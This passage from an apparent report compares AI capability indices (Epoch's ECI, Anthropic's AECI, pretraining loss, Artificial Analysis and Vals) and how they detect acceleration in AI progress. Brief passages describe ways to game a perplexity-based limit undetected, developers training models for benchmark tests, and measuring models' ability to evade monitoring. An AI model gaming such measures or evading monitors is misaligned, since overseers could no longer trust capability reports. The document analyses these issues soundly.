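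The three measures that sped up draw mainly on mathematics and programming. Companies have deliberately worked on both, and a computer can check many of the answers, so both suit reinforcement learning well. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The measures also overlap, since the ECI includes MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and the OTIS Mock AIME. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures would be.

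### How soon an acceleration would show up

All these analyses concerned an acceleration that had begun well over a year earlier. Ho and colleagues also tested how quickly their method could detect a new one. They simulated models whose capability suddenly began improving two, four or eight times as fast, while benchmarks kept getting harder at a steady rate. They generated scores with random noise from these simulated models and benchmarks, then estimated capability from the scores alone. They then fitted a line with one bend to the frontier and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope increased by more than a set factor.

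With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Larger accelerations were not much easier to detect, and the method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

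The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Ho and colleagues recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. On the real data, they counted a change as an acceleration only if the slope at least doubled. The slope rose by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, so the method did not flag the acceleration that Epoch's later studies supported.

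### The frontier in late 2026

The 14-point reasoning trend uses data up to June 2026 and can be extended to judge newer models. The trend column below comes from Epoch's September analysis, and its last two values are extrapolations.

| Date | Model | ECI | Reasoning trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 | +0.1 |
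| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 158.2 | +0.3 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | about 166 | about +3 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 167.9 | about +6 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of the trend. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next record at its release date runs from about 164 to 174, and the model is at the upper edge. If the trend still held, there would be about a 5% chance of a score above that range. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable and mention that AI could be speeding up progress by contributing to AI research, but they stress that Fable 5.2 is just one data point. Epoch's treatment of perfect scores, which Tim H criticised, is also most likely to affect the strongest models.

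A revised score can change how a model compares with the trend. In September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the model an ECI of 166, almost exactly on the trend, but by November Epoch was reporting 169. Between those dates, Epoch switched to the Bayesian method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Using the new method, Epoch estimates a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

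Epoch also calculates versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

Claude Fable 5.2 and the later GPT-6.2 Astra now hold the top two places on the general index, but their scores don't mean they can do an employee's job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

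The newest models have a strong effect on the yearly rate, because points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope. Refitting the reasoning line to different sets of records gives these results:

| Records included | ECI points per year |
|---|---|
| September 2024 to October 2025 (7 models) | 12.7 |
| September 2024 to February 2026 (10 models) | 13.1 |
| September 2024 to June 2026 (13 models) | 14.2 |
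| The same 13, plus GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | about 16 |

The last row is approximate because it combines scores from before and after the change of method. Even so, two models released within a few months raise the rate by more than 10%, even though it is based on almost two years of data.

Uncertainty in the scores has an effect of similar size. Four models set records in 2026 up to June. If all four were at the bottom of their 90% intervals and the other scores were correct, the slope would be 12.3 points a year instead of 14.2. If all four were at the top, it would be 16.3. The four scores are more likely to be wrong in the same direction than if their errors were independent, because the strongest models' scores depend on many of the same difficult benchmarks.

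## Indices built inside Anthropic and METR, and the comparison with pretraining loss

Epoch AI can use only test results that others have published or that it has produced itself. AI companies run many more tests than they publish, often on models that outsiders can't use. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began using its private results in its own index. Late that year, OpenAI and Anthropic released internal data on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text and can be calculated without benchmarks.

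### How Anthropic adapted Epoch's method

Anthropic introduced its index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on tests and risks published with the model. The AECI applies the same equation as Epoch's index to Epoch's public scores merged with Anthropic's own. The merged data covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch's data, and most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic.

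Few models and tests appear in both halves of this data set, so the link is weak. As with the linking model M in the earlier example, one unusual result can shift every score in the other half. Anthropic therefore warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, even though both scales put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Epoch scored Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, while Anthropic scored Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model, at 161.3 in one system card and 159.5 in a later one.

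Even with the extra tests, most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score uncertain. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

To estimate how much the index depends on the choice of benchmarks, Anthropic refits it 100 times, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. That range is probably too narrow. If a score were a plain average of unrelated benchmarks, recalculating it on random 80% subsets would produce only half the spread that entirely new sets of benchmarks would. Resampling also can't measure the effect of skills that Anthropic doesn't test.

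### The slope as a warning sign

Anthropic uses the index to check whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. Under its safety policy, a model crosses a threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

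The index can rule out such a doubling more easily than it can confirm one. If general capability hasn't accelerated, Anthropic can be fairly sure that AI-driven acceleration hasn't happened, but the cause of any acceleration would still have to be found.

The calculation uses only Anthropic's record-setting models. Like Epoch, Anthropic splits the trend at a break date, and it then divides the later slope by the earlier one. Epoch searched for the best-fitting date, but Anthropic simply tries the three models before the newest. For Mythos Preview, the ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3. A set of notes on the system card, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, lists the slopes behind each ratio:

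| Break placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break changes the earlier slope by less than a point a year, so nearly all the variation comes from the later one. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends on two models released about two months apart, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April. A three-point error in Mythos Preview's score would change that slope by about 18 points a year and put the ratio anywhere from 3.1 to 5.4.

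The earlier line starts with Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, around when the public index sped up. A ratio of 2 on AECI would therefore mean that an already fast pace had doubled.

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up, but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace:

- Staff who worked on the advances said that the AI models available at the time had given them little help. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, and also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are confidential.
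- The slope reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed. Any AI contribution would have come from earlier, weaker models.
- In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Research also needs computing power to test ideas, so Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. Doubling it this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.
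- Early reports credited the model with several major research contributions. On closer inspection, these were real but smaller than they had seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a human's plan.

The second reason makes the index less useful as a warning. If a new model speeds up research, the effect appears only in its successors' scores, months later.

### What the later system cards found

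For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used for earlier releases. The model scored 155.5, between Claude Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. It didn't set a record, so the slope ratios stayed the same.

Two later cards show how much scores can change when Anthropic refits the index with new data. The ranges in brackets are Anthropic's 95% intervals.

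| Model | In the Opus 5 card | In the Mythos 5.1 card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), 67 benchmarks | 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5), 97 benchmarks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3), 40 benchmarks | 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1), 64 benchmarks |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | not yet scored | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0), 46 benchmarks |

Mythos 5.1 scores 1.3 points higher than Opus 5 in the newer fit, which puts both models on the same scale, although its first published score was slightly lower than Opus 5's. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The interval for Mythos 5.1 is almost 11 points wide, or about eight months of progress at the pace before Mythos Preview.

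In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were both on the old trend, while Opus 5 was above it. It called the evidence inconclusive and did not read it as a further change of slope. By the time of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview's jump was probably "a one-time event". On this view, the whole trend line moved up and then continued at its old slope. If AI-assisted research were compounding, each new record should be further above the old line than the last, but Mythos 5.1 is above it by about the same margin as other recent Mythos models.

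METR read the index differently after studying AI's effect on research inside Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence of this.

A ratio of 1.9 could come from either a lasting change of pace or a one-off jump. At 67.4 points a year, Mythos Preview would have gained about 11 points over Opus 4.6 in two months, about 9 more than the old trend would give. If Anthropic's models improved by 15 points a year, apart from a single 9-point jump halfway through the first year, a line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year would have a slope of 28.5, or 1.9 times the old pace. After another year at 15 points, a line fitted to both years would have a slope of about 20, or 1.3 times the old pace, whereas a lasting change of pace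 would keep the ratio near 1.9.

But the jump may have been smaller than 9 points. Opus 4.7 was on the old trend, and in the Opus 4.8 card Mythos Preview scores only about 4 points higher than Opus 4.7. A jump of that size would produce a ratio of about 1.4, so explaining METR's figure would require another source of acceleration.

### What outsiders can and can't check

Private data let reviewers examine models that the public never sees. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered two models that the company has no plans to release. Before launching Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR ten working days of access to it, its scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

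METR also ran a few tests of its own. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained all these models on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model would speed up researchers noticeably but probably couldn't fully and reliably automate projects lasting several weeks. METR also suspected that the fourfold productivity gain staff had reported for Mythos Preview was too high.

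Readers of these assessments can't check most of this evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on redacted material. METR added that much of this material could support several interpretations.

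AECI has the same problem. Anyone can apply its method to public scores, but without Anthropic's internal benchmarks they will get different numbers. They also can't tell whether Anthropic has trained its models for those tests, or how the slope would change with a different selection of benchmarks.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR's measurements are easier to compare across companies, because METR gives publicly available models the same tasks. Kinniment and colleagues' update of 20 November 2026 covers time horizons and MCI, METR's composite index. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially and that gains continue on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

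METR tested judgement partly by asking models to design new AI evaluations, but its researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure", and the new tasks illustrate the difficulty. METR now relies on estimates of how long people would need for the longest tasks. Work that requires judgement often has no answer key, so experts have to grade it.

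### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't require graders or ever harder tasks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning and other training come afterwards.

To measure the loss, researchers give the pretrained model text that it hasn't seen before. At each position they note the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p over the whole text, so lower is better:

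loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. When the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is why OpenAI calls the loss log-perplexity. A loss of 0.99 then corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1.

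### The two companies' curves

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on code from its own software that it had kept out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

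*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two line segments to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is so large partly because the earlier slope was close to zero. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Much of the earlier decline therefore came from the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

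Part of the flat stretch could also be an artefact of OpenAI changing its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced fewer, longer tokens, each would be harder to predict, and the loss per token could rise without the model getting worse at predicting the text. Mowshowitz warns that OpenAI may not have corrected for this, and adds that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of test text.

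Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. It also falls over time. Each company measured loss on its own data, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

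### Where loss and the index part

Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on a capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the article, lists the values and labels the scores AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
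| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rises by 22 points while pretraining loss barely changes. That is about a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year, the recent pace of reasoning models on the public index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index.

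The two measures also sped up at different times. The public index began rising faster around April 2024, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat, and the loss began to fall quickly only in 2026. The same fall in loss can therefore come with different gains in the index. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model, the loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points, while from GPT-4o to o3 the loss fell by only 0.002 and the index rose by more than twice as much.

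Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much of the progress in open-weight reasoning models is not reflected in pretraining loss. Among models whose base versions predict text equally well, ECI scores rise over time at 52% of the rate at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The result was similar for code, web pages and other test text. It may not apply to leading closed models, which could depend either more or less on training after pretraining.

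### The case for loss as a measure of pace, and the case against

Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. On this view, the way to follow AI progress is to track how quickly companies get better at training predictors. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Lorica adds that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

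Pachocki also acknowledges four problems listed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Pretraining losses are hard to compare between companies, don't correspond to particular abilities that a safety test could check, and don't reflect advances made outside pretraining. Nobody knows how low they can go.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. A company can change its measured loss by altering how it trains the model or formats the test. And a limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

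Larsen and colleagues describe an extreme way to manipulate the measure. A company could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. Auditors would notice this, but subtler versions might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes in training. Larsen and colleagues still support limits on perplexity as one part of a slowdown, and think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set for all the leading companies.

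Anthropic prefers to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Until the companies use a shared test set, outsiders can't verify Anthropic's or OpenAI's loss curve, because each company measures its own loss on its own data.

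## How commercial indices average test scores, and the gains they report

The testing companies Artificial Analysis and Vals AI run the same tests on every developer's models and publish weighted averages of the results. These averages are easier to understand than Epoch's statistical model but less useful for measuring progress over several years.

### What goes into the Artificial Analysis index

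The current version, 5.0.1, dates from November 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. The last column of the table shows whether the company keeps the questions or answers private.

| Category | Evaluation | What the model does | Weight | Tasks × runs | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | office projects lasting several simulated weeks | 15% | 91 × 1 | yes |
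| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | workflows across simulated business apps | 5% | 657 × 1 | yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | questions about long professional documents | 5% | 100 × 5 | no |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to open-source software | 15% | 132 × 3 | yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | technical work through a command line | 10% | 66 × 3 | no |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | research tasks through a command line | 15% | 70 × 3 | no |
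| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | research-level physics problems | 10% | 40 × 5 | yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | factual questions on 42 topics | 15% | 3,000 × 1 | yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond | a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 1,000 × 1 | no |

Private evaluations carry 60% of the weight, up from 20% in June 2026, because Artificial Analysis wants to make it harder for developers to train their models for the tests. But testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's servers. The article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private ARC-AGI tests on Claude Fable 5 because of a data-retention requirement.

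Programs check the answers on AutomationBench-AA, CritPt and the two Terminal-Bench evaluations. Language models do at least part of the grading on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Luna helps grade evaluations that carry 45% of the weight, including some results from OpenAI's own models. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses a panel of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce bias towards any one model family. The choice of grader seems to matter fairly little. When Artificial Analysis replaced three graders and updated one test in August 2026, most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest change was 2.7 points.

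How a test scores partial success can matter more. On AutomationBench-AA, a model gets credit for each objective it completes, but nothing if it breaks a rule that protects the user's data or systems. In September, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 68.5%, although the model fully completed only 41.6% of the workflows. GDP.pdf gives no partial credit, so an answer that misses a single criterion fails.

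### From nine results to one number

Eight of the nine evaluations produce percentages. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo-style rating. Judges compare two models' work on the same task, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation, and a list of pass-or-fail checks supplies a third comparison. The company combines many such comparisons into one rating per model, with GPT-5.5 at medium effort fixed at 1000. It then converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1:

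AA-Briefcase score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

Ratings below 500 count as 0 and ratings above 2500 as 1. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 in October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating, 1812. That rating converts to 0.656 and has a weight of 15%, so it adds 9.8 points to the model's total. A rating of 1000 would add 3.75 points.

The 2000 in this formula acts as a second weight. If the company divided by 4000 instead, the gap between those two ratings would count half as much, even though AA-Briefcase's nominal weight would still be 15%.

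AA-Omniscience contributes two percentages. Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, has a weight of 10%. The second, with a weight of 5%, is how often the model admits ignorance when it doesn't know the answer. A model that declined every question would therefore get no points for accuracy but all 5 points for admitting ignorance.

Within each category, the company averages the scores according to their weights. For coding, 60% comes from FrontierCode and 40% from Terminal-Bench. The total is the plain average of the four categories. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model designs, worked out these category scores for Mistral Large 4:

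| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 40.6 |
| Coding | 18.9 |
| Science | 13.0 |
| General | 31.7 |
| Average | 26.05 |

The official total is 26.0. Small differences like this one can come from rounding or from the Elo rating. Artificial Analysis freezes the rating used in the total when it adds a model, but the rating on the model's page can keep changing as new comparisons come in.

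### What an average assumes

Epoch estimates from the data how much each benchmark should affect a model's score, but someone has to choose the weights in an average. CritPt and HLE-Diamond both have a weight of 10%, but CritPt has 40 physics problems and HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, so one CritPt problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions.

Changing which tests an index includes can change the size of a gain. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra was 4 points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later the company replaced two tests that together carried 15% of the weight, and the lead grew to 6 points. One of the new tests was Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra led by 19.2 percentage points. The test has a weight of 10%, so it contributes 1.9 points to the lead.

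An average also counts every percentage point on a test equally. On Terminal-Bench, a rise from 50% to 60% adds one point to the index, and so does a rise from 88% to 98%, although the second gain would be almost five times as large on Epoch's S-curve. The average does not adjust for differences in difficulty between tests either. When version 5 launched, the best score was 78% on AutomationBench-AA and 33% on GDP.pdf, and ten more percentage points on either would have added half a point to the index.

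Finally, the total can't exceed 100, and each test stops raising it once models master that test. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which then had a weight of 16%. A perfect score would have added only 1.4 points to the model's total. Version 5 leaves more room for gains. The best scores on each evaluation except AA-Omniscience would together give about 52 of the 85 points available.

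### Gains within one version

Scores are comparable only within a version, and most versions have been short-lived. Version 4.0 lasted from January to June 2026, long enough to show a substantial gain. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported that GPT-5.2 led at launch with 50 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48. By 31 May, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 61, according to a Chinese copy of the rankings, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). On 9 June, a week before replacing version 4.0, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9.

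The frontier rose by about 15 points in the six months between the releases of GPT-5.2 and Fable 5, or about 30 points a year. At that rate it would have reached the maximum of 100 around August 2027, so the pace could not have lasted on this scale, however fast AI improved.

About 4 of the 15 points came from Fable 5, but its score partly reflects Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety filters passed requests to that model in about 8% of the index's tasks. Fable 5 ranked much lower on independent tests that counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. The scale also shifted slightly while version 4.0 was in use, because the company replaced two graders and recalculated the Elo ratings for one test.

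Version 4.1.1, which the company used in August and early September, puts Fable 5 at 62, Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 66. The gain between the two Fable releases is 4 points in 12 weeks, or 17 points a year. Since the published scores are whole numbers, the true rate could be from 13 to 22. The lower rate doesn't show that progress slowed after June, because the two versions used different tests and the second period was short.

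Version 5 can't yet show a long trend, because Artificial Analysis initially rescored few older models. On 2 November, Raschka found version 5 totals for only 15 of the 87 models in the gallery that had a page on the company's site. Globaia, which had used the index to chart progress since 2023, switched to Epoch's index for this reason. Artificial Analysis has made a similar change in its *AI Trends*, which now plots capability over time using the company's new Progress Index. The company estimates this index with item response theory, the branch of statistics behind the ECI. It still uses the Intelligence Index to compare current models.

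### How many laboratories are near the top

Artificial Analysis mostly describes the frontier since late 2022 in terms of who was leading. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) says that one or two laboratories at a time held the frontier for most of that period. Its *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) put OpenAI ahead in early 2025 by a shrinking margin, with Google and xAI close behind, and attributed the latest gains to reasoning models.

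The field seemed to open up in the summer of 2026. In early June, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50 on version 4.1. By 17 July there were six such laboratories:

| Laboratory | Best model | Score on version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 57 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | 54 |
| Z AI | GLM-5.2 | 51 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 |

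When version 5 launched in October, fewer companies appeared to be close to the top score. Anthropic and OpenAI had the five highest-scoring models, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57. Google came next with 50, and Moonshot AI's best model had 46. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model was 12 points, compared with 3 on version 4.3. New releases and new tests each account for some of the difference.

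### Buying points with more computation

Many reasoning models have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they write out before answering. More effort usually means higher scores and higher costs. Artificial Analysis lists each setting separately, but frontier scores usually come from the most expensive settings.

For Claude Opus 5.5, the choice of setting makes a difference of 23 points:

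| Model and setting | Score on version 5 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 35 | $0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum effort | 55 | $1.27 |

At low effort, the leading model scores slightly below Anthropic's much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort, which scores 36. The effort setting made less difference on earlier versions of the index. On version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 58 at low effort to 66 at maximum, while writing 11 times as much text.

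Part of a gain from one model to the next can come from spending more on each answer. In January, running GPT-5.2 on all ten tests in version 4.0 cost $2,322. In June, running Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam alone cost about $2,200. The 15-point rise between these models was measured at the most expensive settings on offer, so a user with a fixed budget could see a quite different gain.

Two comparisons, each within a single version of the index, suggest that much of the recent progress did not come from spending more per task. On version 4.1, OpenAI's best score rose from 55 with GPT-5.5 to 59 with GPT-5.6 Sol, while the cost per task rose only from $0.99 to $1.04. On version 4.1.1, Fable 5.1 at its second-highest setting scored 65 at $2.72 a task, compared with 62 at $3.14 for Fable 5. Some of that saving came from Anthropic's 75% cut in the price of reusing stored input. Prices are an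 imperfect guide to computation because companies can change them at will.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied the whole market using more than 21,000 posted prices and found that quality-adjusted prices for AI output fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. But the cost of a completed task stopped falling, because the number of tokens reasoning models used per task rose faster than the price per token fell.

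Zhu estimated the quality of models from their benchmark scores. Leaving out benchmarks that might have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but it changed the yearly fall in price by 0.49 log points. The rate changed because it depends on the distances between models, which shifted even though the order stayed almost the same. Growth rates from capability indices also depend on these distances, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that the growth rate is reliable.

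### The Vals Index

Vals AI concentrates on professional work and bases its weights on the size of each sector of the American economy. To get each weight, Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) divides the sector's approximate share of US GDP by the combined share of all four sectors, 15.3%:

| Sector | Share of US GDP | Weight in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 8.0% | 52% |
| Coding | 5.6% | 37% |
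| Legal work | 1.2% | 8% |
| Tax | 0.5% | 3% |

Vals uses the whole information sector as a stand-in for coding. It has eight tests in total, six of them private, and averages the tests in each sector to get that sector's score. Vals calls the weighting a "vast oversimplification" of how AI might affect the economy.

The weights decide who leads. On 25 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 70.1, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 69.2. With equal weights for the four sectors, Gemini 4 Neon would have been 7 points ahead:

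| | Finance | Coding | Legal | Tax | Vals Index | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.5 | 78.2 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 70.1 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 72.6 | 72.5 | 38.0 | 54.9 | 69.2 | 59.5 |

A rising total can also hide declines. Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 62.5 on the index, almost 10 points more than Kimi K3. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 17% to 64%, which alone added 5.7 points. Scores on legal research and tax questions each fell by more than 8 percentage points, but together these declines took only about 0.6 points off the total.

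The current version of the Vals Index, 2.2, dates from 19 October 2026, so it covers a short period. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led at the start with 70.85, and Fable 5.2 took the lead in November with 71.31, a gain of less than half a point. Vals later lowered both scores, to 69.45 and 70.06, without changing the version number. Fable 5.2's score fell by 1.25 points, more than twice the earlier gain, entirely because of a lower result on one coding test, Vibe Code Bench.

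Vals AI publishes standard errors for its scores, while Artificial Analysis gives none for its headline totals. Vals notes that for tests it runs only once, these errors don't cover the randomness in a model's answers. It also tested Fable 5.2 at high effort and GPT-6.1 Terra at maximum, so the index doesn't compare all models at their highest effort settings.

### Commercial interests

Both companies do business with the industry they rank. Artificial Analysis worked with Anthropic to test Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 before their release, launched a benchmark in partnership with Google DeepMind, and offers a product for building custom benchmarks. In September 2026 it also launched the Cyber Index, a separate composite for security work. Partners in that index include NVIDIA and IBM, as well as Vercel and Collinear AI, which contributed tests. Companies also created some of the evaluations in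 the main index. Zapier, which sells workflow automation, created AutomationBench, and Cognition, which sells AI coding tools, created FrontierCode.

Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Vals AI, and its *Investing in Vals* describes the company as a layer of trust between models and their users. Sacra's profile *Vals AI* explains that the public rankings attract press coverage and lend credibility to the private evaluations that Vals sells. This gives Vals a reason to be accurate, since customers would have little use for rankings they didn't trust.

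Vals also licenses private practice sets to companies for their own testing, and provides evidence that results on them correlate with results on its secret test sets. A developer could therefore raise its model's ranking by using a practice set to guide training, without seeing the secret test questions.

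## What rising Arena ratings say about capability

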